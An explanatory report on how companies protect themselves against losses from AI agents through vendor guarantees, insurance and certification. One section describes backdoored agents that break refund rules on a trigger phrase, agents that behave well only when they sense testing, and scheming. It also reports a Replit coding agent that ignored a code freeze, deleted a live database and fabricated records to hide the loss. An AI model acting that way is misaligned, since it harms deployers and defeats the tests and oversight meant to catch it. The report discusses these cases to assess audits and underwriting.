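# Insurance, warranties and certification for enterprise AI agents

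## How a company can be protected when an AI agent fails

An AI agent is a system that uses a large language model to plan and take actions, such as issuing refunds or changing code, with little human supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, pay suppliers, keep books and write software. Their mistakes can cost somebody money, and a company that buys an agent can protect itself in three ways. The seller may promise a payment or refund if the agent falls short. An insurer may agree to cover certain losses for a fee. An outside auditor may test and certify the agent, which provides no compensation but may help the buyer learn about the product.

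### The parties, and who loses money

The model provider trains the underlying language model; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. The vendor builds an agent on such a model and sells it. The deployer buys the agent and puts it to work, and the customer interacts with it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives Cursor (coding) and Harvey (legal work) as examples of companies that build agents, and JP Morgan Chase as an example of a deployer. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents, so the paper's optimism about that market deserves some skepticism.

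The insurer, the reinsurer and the auditor are outside this chain. The insurer's underwriter decides whether to cover an applicant and on what terms. A reinsurer insures insurers, which lets an insurer write larger policies than its own capital could support. An auditor checks an agent and the company responsible for it against a written standard.

A hypothetical retailer uses a customer-service agent that handles 1,000,000 conversations a year and can grant refunds without an employee's approval. If a customer requests a refund that the retailer's rules exclude and the agent grants it, the retailer loses its own money. Insurers call this a first-party loss, meaning damage to the policyholder's own funds, systems or operations.

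The agent can also err in the other direction, by promising a refund that the retailer then declines to pay. The customer may sue, and the retailer faces liability, a legal duty to compensate someone else. Something close to this happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's employees later said that the airline did not permit this. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and, as Mondaq reports, awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. A small-claims ruling settles little law elsewhere, but in this case the company that dealt with the customer had to pay. A deployer in that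 position has to rely on its vendor's contract or its own insurance to recover any of the money.

### The terms of an insurance policy

The premium is the price the policyholder pays in advance, usually for a year of cover. The deductible is the part of a covered loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything. The limit is the most the insurer will pay under the policy, often in total for the year.

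An insurer calculates expected loss by multiplying how often it predicts something will go wrong by the average cost when it does. If the retailer's agent errs in 0.1% of its one million conversations a year, the expected annual loss is 1,000 times the average cost of an error. Insurers then adjust this figure for the type of system, for profit and for losses that could affect many policyholders at once.

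Insurance for AI agents faces two familiar problems, adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection arises when an insurer charges every company the same price because it cannot tell careful ones from careless ones. The careful companies find the price too high and leave, while the careless ones stay. For example, if two retailers buy the same agent but only one has employees check large refunds, a single price favors the retailer without checks. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk once someone else will pay for the losses. The careful retailer might stop checking refunds after it buys a policy. Deductibles partly address this because the policyholder still pays part of every loss.

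### One wrong refund under each protection

| Protection | Who pays | When | What the buyer learns about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's promise | The vendor | The agent misses a target in the contract, or the buyer asks for its money back in time | Which measures the vendor is willing to stand behind |
| Insurance policy | The insurer, above the deductible and up to the limit | An event that the policy covers causes a loss | How an underwriter rates the controls around the agent, if the insurer shares this |
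| Certificate | Nobody | Never | That the agent met a standard when the auditor examined it |

A vendor's promise may be a warranty (the product will perform as stated, with a remedy if it does not) or an indemnity (the vendor will pay another party's losses or legal costs if a stated event happens). Many promises are narrower than either word suggests. For example, the software company Intercom sells a customer-service agent named Fin. Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* counts the agent as up whenever it can generate text responses to customers' inquiries, even if it grants the wrong refund.

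Intercom makes two further offers that pay money. Under its *Fin Guarantee* (2025), a new customer who is dissatisfied within 90 days, and who has used the agent for at least 250 paid conversations, can get back what it spent on Fin, up to $1 million. The retailer could use this to leave, but the refund covers only what it paid for the agent, not what the agent gave away. Intercom's *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* offers high-volume customers $1 million if Fin's resolution rate, roughly the share of conversations that the agent settles, does not reach 65%. According to Fin's own page, that programme is open only to customers with more than 250,000 conversations a month, three times the retailer's volume. Even a retailer that qualified would gain little after a wrong refund, because a shopper who receives money that was not due has no reason to complain, and the conversation probably counts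 as resolved.

A company can buy affirmative cover, which is insurance that explicitly covers AI failure. From 1 January 2027, the US insurer Cowbell will sell small and medium-sized businesses a policy that covers their own losses and claims by others. Payment requires an "AI Incident". According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), this includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval or producing inaccurate output.

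Cowbell's cover for lost funds extends to money "lost through manipulation, unapproved actions, or control failures", so whether it would pay for the wrong refund depends on what caused the error. The refund would count as manipulation if a customer tricked the agent, or as an unapproved action if it exceeded a limit above which an employee must approve. But if the retailer gave the agent full authority over refunds and it misread a date, neither description fits well, and the retailer would have to argue that its controls had failed. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) relays an easier case from the insurer, in which the agent bypasses the company's approval step. A payments agent misreads approval statuses and releases money without human sign-off, and the company cannot recover part of it because a supplier has gone into liquidation.

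These descriptions come from an announcement, but the contract determines what is covered. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 insurance products and exclusion forms with 55 kinds of AI threat. It treats insurers' public descriptions as an upper bound on the cover that a buyer can observe, because marketing language and policy wording can differ.

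The deductible also limits what the retailer can recover. One refund to one shopper will almost never exceed it, so the retailer bears that loss whatever the policy covers. A thousand such refunds might exceed it together if the insurer must treat them as a single loss. Aggregation clauses in the policy define when related errors count as one loss. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers should specify, for instance, whether similar false statements caused by one bad dataset count as one.

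A retailer without a dedicated AI policy might turn to an older one. If that policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses, lawyers and insurers call the cover silent, and the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced. An insurer can remove the doubt with an exclusion, a clause that removes a class of losses from the cover. The retailer might also check its cyber policy, but most cyber policies are written for security events, such as an intruder or a stolen password, and the refund agent used access that the retailer had deliberately given it. In Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), Karthik Ramakrishnan, the head of the AI insurance firm Armilla AI, calls losses with no conventional attacker "the harder cases".

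Applying for insurance teaches the retailer mostly about how it manages its agent. Bacudo reports that Cowbell's underwriters look at observability (how the business monitors its AI tools), autonomy (what authority the tools have) and governance (what controls surround them). These are sensible things to ask about, but an applicant can answer well without knowing how often its agent grants a wrong refund. Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely more on audits and technical tests because, they say, policyholders often answer such questionnaires incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose.

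Companies can have AI agents certified against AIUC-1, a standard written by AIUC. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists the customer-service risks that the standard addresses, though Fin is a certified vendor and so not a neutral source. The risks include hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact), weak procedures for handing a case to a human, and unsafe tool calls, which would probably include a wrong refund. Certification starts with deciding the scope, followed by evidence collection, technical testing and a final audit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, independent evaluators review the evidence in the audit and decide whether the agent meets the standard.

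The certificate does not entitle the retailer to any payment for the wrong refund. The refund also doesn't prove that the auditor was wrong, because an agent can pass the audit and still err once in a thousand conversations, unless the standard demands a lower rate. A certificate's financial value is indirect. Fortune (2025) reports that Rune Kvist of AIUC hopes agents that pass the audit will get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. The comparison holds if the audit tests for the failures that cause losses, as crash tests do for cars.

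### Error rates and hidden goals

The first of two hypothetical versions of the retailer's agent grants a wrong refund at random in 0.1% of conversations. An auditor who runs 3,000 realistic test conversations can expect to see about three errors, and has only a 5% chance of seeing none (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). The auditor can therefore estimate this agent's error rate by testing, and more tests would make the estimate more precise.

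The second agent follows the refund rules in every ordinary conversation and breaks them only in a situation it recognises, such as when a message contains a certain phrase. Unless the auditor happens to use that phrase, the tests will find no errors, whether there are 3,000 or three million. In live use, the agent might go a year without granting a wrong refund, then grant thousands in an afternoon once the phrase has spread among customers. An agent that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, could also follow the rules during tests and break them at other times.

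The second agent has a hidden goal, meaning one that it pursues in at least some situations and that its developer or operator neither intended nor knows about. "Goal" here means what the agent reliably brings about, whether or not it feels or wants anything. Trout and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which an attacker plants manipulated examples in a model's training data to create a backdoor. The model then acts normally unless a specific trigger is present. Their four types of agent failure also include alignment failures, where a system pursues objectives that differ from what its developer or customer intended. One example is scheming, in which a model covertly works towards aims of its own.

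One incident cited as an alignment failure involved a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent had been told to freeze all changes, but it deleted a live database and fabricated about 4,000 records to cover the loss. This shows an agent disobeying a plain instruction and obscuring the result, but it is weaker evidence of a hidden goal. A single episode cannot show whether the agent would do the same whenever a certain situation arose, and the damage was the kind people notice.

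For an insurer, the two refund agents are very different risks. Leung and colleagues adapt a classical list of conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses happen by chance, that the insurer can assess their likelihood and severity, and that they occur independently. The risk from the first agent meets these three conditions fairly well. A loss caused by the second may still be an accident from the retailer's point of view, so the insurer may well owe payment but cannot estimate the loss from the agent's past behaviour. Losses are also not independent, since every company that deploys the same agent has the same flaw. The retailer, and perhaps the vendor and the model provider too, knows no more about the risk than the underwriter does, so this is not quite the usual case of adverse selection, in which the buyer knows more than the insurer.

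Underwriters and auditors have two main kinds of test, performance evaluations and red teaming. A performance evaluation measures how often a system fails under the conditions expected in use. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers without claims records use the results in place of their usual tables of past losses. This suits the first agent, but it works for the second only if the simulated conversations include the decisive situation and the agent treats them as real. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, is more likely to expose the second agent's failure because they look for unusual situations, but they still have to find the right one. Research on pricing also starts from behavior that someone can record. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sets out to map "observable agent behavior" to the loss figures that an insurance contract needs.

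In a test of ordinary conversations, the second agent looks better than the first because it makes no errors and the first makes three. An underwriter who priced on those results alone would charge less to insure it, and an auditor would pass it more readily. The question for every contract, policy and standard on offer is whether it would let an underwriter or auditor tell the second agent from a reliable one, or whether it measures only how often an agent makes visible errors.

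## What vendors and model providers promise in their contracts

In 2023 authors and artists were suing AI companies over the works used to train their models, and businesses that published a model's output had reason to fear being sued too. Several model providers responded by offering to indemnify their customers. When Anthropic did so near the end of the year, it joined Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Model providers still promise more about intellectual property than about other risks, such as an agent giving away a retailer's money.

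### The copyright indemnities

Each offer came with conditions. Microsoft's indemnity, announced in September 2023, protected business customers of its Copilot assistants if they had used the product's built-in filters. Google Cloud gave one indemnity for claims about its training data and another for claims about generated output, the second on the assumption that the customer was following "responsible AI practices". In its *Business Terms* (November 2023), OpenAI agreed to pay damages and settlements if someone claimed that its services, including the training data, infringed their rights. It excluded claims that arose from the customer's inputs, from fine-tuning (further training on the customer's data), or from an application the customer had built, if the claim would not have arisen without that application.

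Anthropic's terms took effect on 1 January 2024 for companies that use its models through its API, the interface that other software connects to. Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification* quotes the announcement, in which Anthropic offered to defend customers against copyright claims over their authorized use and to pay any approved settlement or judgment.

By late 2026 the wording had changed more than the substance. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover claims over a model's output unless the customer knew or should have known that the output was infringing, or "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filters and safety features. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI also promised not to reduce this protection materially without the customer's written agreement, which the 2023 terms did not promise. The indemnity clause no longer mentions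 training data. (A later revision of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.) Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* still mention training data and cover any intellectual property right, but they exclude patented inventions in an output and trademark disputes over an output's use in trade. The April 2026 list of indemnified products from Google Cloud (2026) includes several for building agents, but the indemnity still concerns intellectual property.

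One exception could hurt buyers of agents in particular. Anthropic will not pay to the extent that a claim arises from combining its services or outputs with technology or content that it did not provide, and OpenAI has a similar exception. An agent combines a provider's model with technology and content from others, such as a vendor's software and a retailer's order database. Anthropic's phrase "to the extent" suggests that the exception excludes only claims that the combination caused, but a vendor would probably have to argue for that reading.

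### Accuracy, damages and caps

Most mistakes an agent can make have nothing to do with intellectual property. Anthropic does not warrant that outputs are accurate, and its customers must acknowledge that factual assertions "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". That is sensible advice for someone reading a chatbot's answer, but it suits agents poorly, because a retailer that had to check every refund would gain little from having an agent issue them.

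OpenAI does not promise accuracy either, but it does warrant that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which mostly explains what a product does and how to use it. A customer could perhaps argue that a model that secretly disregarded a developer's instructions did not conform to documentation on how the model follows them. Of all these terms, this warranty is the closest to a promise that a model with a hidden goal might breach. The customer would still have to prove what the model had been doing and overcome the limits on damages.

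Both companies generally refuse to pay consequential damages, which are indirect losses from a failure, such as sales lost while a system is down. Anthropic's list includes lost revenue, goodwill and data, so a vendor could expect no compensation if its agent erased an order history. Money paid out in wrong refunds is harder to classify. Lawyers might disagree about whether it is a direct result of the agent's error or a consequence of the retailer's decision to let the agent pay without approval.

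OpenAI and Anthropic cap the damages a customer can recover at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. Suppose a small vendor pays a model provider $100,000 a year, and its agent grants 20,000 wrong refunds of $80 each in one afternoon. The loss is $1.6 million. Even if the vendor proved a breach of contract and a tribunal counted the whole loss as direct damage, the provider would owe only $100,000. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence or willful misconduct. Anthropic lists no such exception, though its cap applies only as far as the law permits. Neither company caps its copyright indemnity.

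For products still in preview, the customer gets less again. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* and the equivalent terms from Google Cloud remove the indemnity and lower the cap:

| Provider | Promise about performance | Usual cap | Cap for preview products |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (May 2025) | Services match the documentation | 12 months' fees | No liability |
| Anthropic | None | 12 months' fees | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less |
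| Google Cloud | None for preview products | 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas | $25,000 or the usual cap, whichever is less |

A company that tries out a provider's newest agent features while they are in preview therefore does so almost entirely at its own risk.

### Who answers for an agent's actions

OpenAI's terms for its own autonomous agents, which it calls "dots", and for related features now include this sentence: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." The customer must also set limits, review what the agents do and take responsibility for transactions. If a payment goes wrong, OpenAI expects the customer to raise it with the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas dates these duties to 30 September 2026.

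A vendor that builds an agent on OpenAI's models must indemnify OpenAI under the Services Agreement. If a shopper sues OpenAI over something the vendor's application did, the vendor has to pay for OpenAI's defense and any damages. Anthropic's business customers give a narrower indemnity, which covers claims over their own data and over uses that break Anthropic's rules, but not every claim related to their applications. Anthropic's commercial terms have no separate clause on agents' actions, but users of its consumer products accept that "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended", in a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces.

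Google defines AI agents as systems that "perform actions or tasks on behalf of Customer in a supervised or autonomous manner". ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google Cloud extended its use restrictions to agents and added breaches involving agents to its indemnification clause. The change appears to expand what customers must indemnify Google for, because Google's own indemnity covers only intellectual property claims. A language model writes ConductAtlas's summaries, so buyers should check the contract itself.

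None of these published terms commits a provider to pay for an agent's harmful actions, though large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms in private. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* describes how companies without such protection keep a human in the workflow so that someone is accountable for a costly mistake, and therefore lose part of the saving that led them to buy an agent.

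### Guarantees from companies that sell agents

Agent vendors will put more money behind their products, at least in customer service. Several vendors compete with Intercom's two offers for Fin. Fini (2024) lets a large new customer cancel and owe nothing for its first 90 days if the agent misses its targets, including resolving 90% of "eligible queries". The startup Open exceeds Intercom's ceiling in *we'll refund every dollar, up to $2M, if our AI agent disappoints*, and the customer doesn't have to show that the agent missed any target. Richpanel guarantees a 50% resolution rate.

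| Offer | When the vendor pays | Minimum use | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom, refund for Fin | Customer is dissatisfied within 90 days | 250 paid conversations | Fin fees back, up to $1 million |
| Fin, Success Program | Resolution rate stays below 65% | More than 250,000 conversations a month | $1 million |
| Fini | Agent misses its targets in the first 90 days | 100,000 interactions | Owes no fees for the period |
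| Open | Customer is dissatisfied within 120 days | 500 paid conversations | Open fees back, up to $2 million |

The exceptions mostly protect vendors from customers. Intercom can reject a refund request that it considers an illegitimate attempt to avoid paying for a service the customer "actually received and enjoyed", and it can withdraw the offer at any time. Richpanel's customers must supply accurate business information and working credentials for the agent's tools, and must not steer suitable conversations away from the agent without notice. Richpanel can deny a claim if it shows that the customer's actions materially caused the shortfall.

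Fin's $1 million payment is the only one in the table that is not a refund or a waiver of fees. Fin reports an average resolution rate of 76%, 11 points above the 65% threshold below which it pays. Some customers could still fall short, since an executive at the software company Lightspeed says on the same page that Fin resolves "up to 65%" of conversations. But customers have to apply for the program, which may let Fin turn away the difficult ones. At an assumed price of $1 per resolved conversation, a customer with 250,000 conversations a month and a 65% resolution rate would pay about $1.95 million a year, so the guarantee would return about half of that.

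Fin's ordinary pricing works as a weaker kind of guarantee, because Intercom charges for each conversation the agent resolves. "We now carry a lot of the risk", an Intercom representative says in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. Intercom earns less when Fin fails to resolve conversations, but a wrong refund probably still counts as a resolution, so Intercom collects its fee. Vendors can also pass the risk of a performance guarantee to an insurer. Superscript (2023), a broker, has offered them guarantees backed by aiSure, a product of the reinsurer Munich Re.

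### What a warranty tells the buyer

A guarantee that rarely pays out might still be useful as evidence of quality. The economist George Akerlof described how used-car buyers who cannot spot the bad cars offer too little for the good ones, a problem called adverse selection. A warranty can solve this problem because it costs the seller more on a bad car than on a good one.

The argument fits in one line of algebra. Let W be the payment if the product fails, g the probability that a good product fails, b the higher probability that a bad one does, and S the extra profit that a vendor expects from offering the warranty. Only the good vendor gains from offering it when

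g × W < S < b × W.

If a warranty pays $1 million when a product fails, it costs the good vendor, whose product has a 2% chance of failure, $20,000 on average. It costs the bad vendor, whose product has a 30% chance, $300,000. If offering the warranty brings in $100,000 of extra profit before payouts, only the good vendor will offer it, so the buyer can tell the two apart without testing either product.

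This depends on the payment being large, the buyer being able to collect it, and the failure being one the buyer cares about. A refund of fees is a fairly small payment. Fin's 65% threshold is some evidence of how many conversations the agent will close, but almost none of whether it will close them correctly.

A hidden goal breaks the argument at an earlier step, because a warranty can reveal only what the vendor knows about its product, and the vendor does not know about the goal. Vendors whose agents have such a goal and vendors whose agents do not will estimate the same expected cost, and both will offer the warranty. A promise to pay for losses of any kind would still compensate the buyer and give the vendor a reason to look harder for hidden goals, but it would not show the buyer which agent has one.

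### The record of cybersecurity warranties

The quality of security software is also hard to see, because a useless product seems to work until someone attacks. In *Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products*, Woods and Simpson examined theoretically whether warranties could solve this problem. In 2020, Woods and Moore compared the theory with the terms of actual warranties in *Cyber warranties*.

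The study searched the web for combinations of words such as "warranty", "indemnity" and "cyber" until no new warranties appeared, and found 15. For some, it had only the vendor's description, not the contract. It sorted the terms into what the vendor covered, what the buyer had to do, and what the vendor excluded.

Ten of the 15 covered only defects in the product, and the remedy was to repair or replace it. The other five paid for the consequences of an attack, with limits between $10,000 and $5 million. Four of these covered the buyer's own costs, such as investigators and notices to customers, and one covered only ransom payments. None of the 15 covered regulatory fines or the buyer's liability to others.

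Some contracts excluded the cases in which a buyer would most want help. A firm that reviewed source code for flaws excluded attacks through unknown vulnerabilities, and counted only 122 listed vulnerabilities as known. A backup provider excluded breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A monitoring firm paid only for attacks by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and patient intruders, although cruder attacks should be easier to detect. Many contracts also required "proper" maintenance without defining it.

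Woods and Moore conclude that the warranties moved too little risk to the vendors to fix the market. They also reject the view that the warranties were pure marketing, because a vendor that has to write down its exclusions finds it harder to exaggerate what its product can do. The study has a small sample and leaves out price, so a vendor with a poor product might have charged more to cover warranty claims.

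Later evidence is thin and comes from an interested party. Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, notes that the security company CrowdStrike paid no claims in the first four years of its breach warranty, and calls this proof that such warranties are largely marketing. But a vendor might pay no claims because its product is excellent, or because its product is mediocre and the warranty has strict exclusions, and the lack of payouts alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

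The customer-service guarantees resemble the ten product warranties more than the five that paid for attacks. Vendors refund the price, or pay a fixed sum when a metric falls short, but don't cover the buyer's losses. Their exclusions are still worth reading for the reason Woods and Moore give. For example, Fini's promise covers only "eligible" queries, so a buyer knows to ask which queries qualify.

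### The refund agent's losses

The hypothetical retailer's agent handles about 247,000 conversations in 90 days. If it errs at random in 0.1% of them and an average wrong refund costs $80, the retailer loses nearly $20,000. At $1 per resolution and Fin's average resolution rate, the retailer would pay about $187,000 in fees over the same period. Intercom's guarantee could therefore refund far more than the retailer lost to these errors in the first 90 days, but the retailer would have to give up the agent and would get nothing for later errors. If a hidden goal in the agent cost the retailer $1.6 million in an afternoon, the refund would cover at most about 12% of the loss, and only if it happened within the first 90 days.

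Model providers' indemnities cover intellectual property claims, so they do not apply when a customer sues over a refund that an agent promised, as an Air Canada passenger did. None of the vendor guarantees covers legal liability either.

The model provider might pay if the agent copied a competitor's product guide into its replies and the competitor sued for infringement. But the provider's contract is with the vendor, so the retailer benefits only if the vendor passes that protection on in its own contract with the retailer.

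The reason an agent fails makes almost no difference to these promises. An unhappy Fin customer can ask for its money back without giving a reason, so Intercom would return the same fees whether the agent made random errors or pursued a hidden goal. The Success Program would probably pay in neither case, because its only trigger is the resolution rate. The causes that do matter are companies' own actions, namely a customer switching off a filter or keeping conversations from the agent, or a provider being grossly negligent.

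A customer on OpenAI's terms could try to escape the liability cap by arguing gross negligence if the provider had evidence that the model had a hidden goal and sold it anyway. If nobody knew about the goal, that argument would be very hard to make. The customer could then argue only that the service did not match its documentation, and could recover at most a year's fees.

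## What insurance policies cover and exclude

If a retailer's agent gives away $1.6 million in an afternoon and the vendor owes at most a refund of its fees, the retailer will probably look next to its existing insurance. Much of the wording in those policies dates from before companies used AI agents.

### Older policies that do not mention AI

Most sizable companies carry several kinds of insurance. Commercial general liability (CGL) insurance pays when the company is liable for bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Professional liability insurance, or errors and omissions (E&O), pays when a mistake in the company's work costs a client money. Technology companies buy a version of it for software. Cyber insurance covers break-ins and data breaches. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims against executives over how they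 ran the company.

These policies can cover an AI loss without mentioning AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy could pay for a data breach that involves an AI system, and a technology E&O policy could pay when a software error makes a vendor liable. Another firm, Jones Day (2026), adds that D&O or cyber insurance might cover investors' claims that a company exaggerated its AI capabilities. Cyber or property insurance might cover lost business when an AI logistics platform fails.

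Trout and colleagues estimate that insurers carry more than 90% of their agent risk in this silent form, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Their group is led by a company that sells the alternative, but the problem is real. Silent cover leaves the risk unpriced and hides which claims involve AI, so the insurer learns little from paying them.

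*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026) reports an analysis that the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, adapted from work by the broker Aon. The analysis compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance, and classes 90 of the 112 combinations (80%) as excluded, nine as limited and 13 as available. This does not mean that 80% of AI losses are uninsured, because a company needs only one policy that pays, and some combinations, such as employment insurance and a patent claim, would not be expected to provide cover.

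Silent cover would probably not pay for the retailer's wrong refunds. Nobody suffered an injury, so the CGL policy does not apply, and no client lost money, so E&O insurance does not either. A cyber claim is doubtful because there was no intruder. Covering lost funds generally requires a separate crime policy, which CSIS says most companies do not carry. Even those policies mostly cover theft and fraud by people.

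If a retailer's AI agent told a shopper that two cleaning products were safe to mix, and the fumes injured the shopper, a commercial general liability (CGL) policy would probably cover the claim unless the insurer had added an exclusion.

### The exclusions that took effect in 2026

US insurers rely heavily on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk. In January 2026, three optional ISO endorsements, which are amendments an insurer attaches to a policy, took effect. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big “I”, an association of insurance agents, describes all three. CG 40 47 is the broadest and removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the coverage for personal and advertising injury arising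 out of generative AI. CG 35 08 applies to a separate policy for products and completed work, and removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI.

All three share a definition of generative AI. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines it as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", including text, images, audio, video or code. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, a refund agent built on a language model would count as generative AI even when it causes harm through an action rather than through content it created.

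Trout and colleagues consider the definition workable for an exclusion, but point out that it groups chatbots that wait for the next question with agents that carry out plans. ISO may soon separate the two. According to CSIS, ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI.

Some insurers write their own, broader exclusions. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one for any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote what it calls an absolute exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. It applies to all types of AI.

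| Exclusion | Link to AI that removes the cover | Whose use of AI counts |
|---|---|---|
| ISO forms | Injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI | Anyone's |
| Wording quoted by Dubose and Van Houten | Claim "in any way involving" actual or alleged use of generative AI | The policyholder's |
| W.R. Berkley | Claim arising from actual or alleged use, deployment or development of any AI | Anyone's |

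These differences could decide a claim. If a supplier's chatbot gives the retailer false safety information that the retailer passes on to shoppers, the retailer has not itself used AI. The wording that Dubose and Van Houten quote might leave the cover in place, but Berkley's would remove it. The word "alleged" could also let an insurer refuse a claim because of an accusation in a lawsuit. People who sue businesses usually want an insurer to be able to pay, so some may learn to leave AI out of their complaints.

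The ISO wording is narrower but still broad. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later injury, the exclusion could apply to the claim. Courts have not yet settled how far the exclusion reaches. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, said there was still no leading case on the AI exclusions (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

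The ISO forms affect coverage for the cleaning-product injury but not for the retailer's wrong refunds, a kind of loss that commercial general liability (CGL) policies never covered. Exclusions in errors and omissions (E&O) policies matter more to vendors, because their customers mostly sue over financial losses.

### How many insurers use the exclusions

Companies that have filed AI exclusions with state regulators include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, Great American and Fairfax, according to CSIS, and Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance, according to Trout and colleagues. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed them in 2026.

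Estimates differ on what share of exclusions regulators approved. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) reports that Insuraviews, which analyzes insurers' filings, found an approval rate of just over 41% from January 1 to April 21, with fewer than 1% rejected. Both figures could be right if most of the remaining filings were still pending, in which case regulators had approved nearly all the filings they had ruled on. Their reasons for refusing exclusions included overly broad language, a missing definition of generative AI and conflicts with new state AI laws.

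The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage later counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Rosanes notes that every state except Minnesota had at least one, and that the number had been zero in mid-2025. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states probably accounts for 40 records, so the total overstates the number of companies involved. Insuraviews found that seven insurers had made over 60% of the filings it studied.

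These figures don't measure how many policyholders have lost cover, because insurers often file a form so that they can use it later. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. A co-founder of Testudo, which insures companies against AI lawsuits and so stands to gain from every exclusion, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately.

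A company that checks only its main policy could also miss an exclusion. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss exceeds the limit of the policy beneath them. A retailer could be covered for the first $1 million of an injury claim but not for the rest.

### Why cyber policies went the other way

Most cyber insurers have clarified that the involvement of AI does not remove cover. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes endorsements that still treat a security failure caused by AI as a security failure, and a payment made on a deepfaked instruction as fraud. Serene Davis of the insurer QBE similarly calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk" in Claims Journal. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026.

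These additions can have low limits. Salangsang gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover whose policies would pay only $500,000 for an AI claim because of a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. The additions also may not cover companies that buy agents. AXA XL's generative AI endorsement, launched in October 2024, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models against poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act. CSIS notes that it excludes companies that use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT, so it would probably exclude the retailer too.

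Even when a cyber policy's wording has been clarified to address AI, it still covers only losses that involve a cyber event. QBE says the policy pays if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. An agent that approves improper refunds unnoticed may never cause such an incident, so the policy may not cover the loss.

### Cover that pays when a measurement falls short

Since 2018 Munich Re has offered aiSure, a policy that pays if an AI system performs below an agreed level. The insurer and the customer agree on the measure, such as accuracy or error rate, and the required level. A payment condition tied to a measured value is called a parametric trigger. In 2026 Munich Re partnered with Mosaic, a specialty insurer, to offer cover of up to €15 million.

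CSIS mentions one insured system, an AI tool for screening mortgage applications that Munich Re itself evaluated. A policy for such a tool could work as follows, using invented figures. The insurer and lender agree that the tool should misjudge no more than 1% of applications, that each error above this level costs the lender $500 in repeated work, and that the lender bears the first $10,000 of the loss. Over three months, the tool screens 20,000 applications, and reviewers find that it misjudged 320, or 1.6%. That is 120 more than the 200 errors allowed at the agreed rate, so the loss is $60,000 and the insurer pays $50,000.

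The payment can be written as

payment = min(L, max(0, (m − a) × n × c − d)),

where m is the measured error rate, a the agreed rate, n the number of applications, c the agreed cost of an error, d the deductible and L the limit. Here (0.016 − 0.01) × 20,000 × $500 − $10,000 = $50,000. Nobody has to prove negligence or work out why the tool got worse, and this is the attraction of the design.

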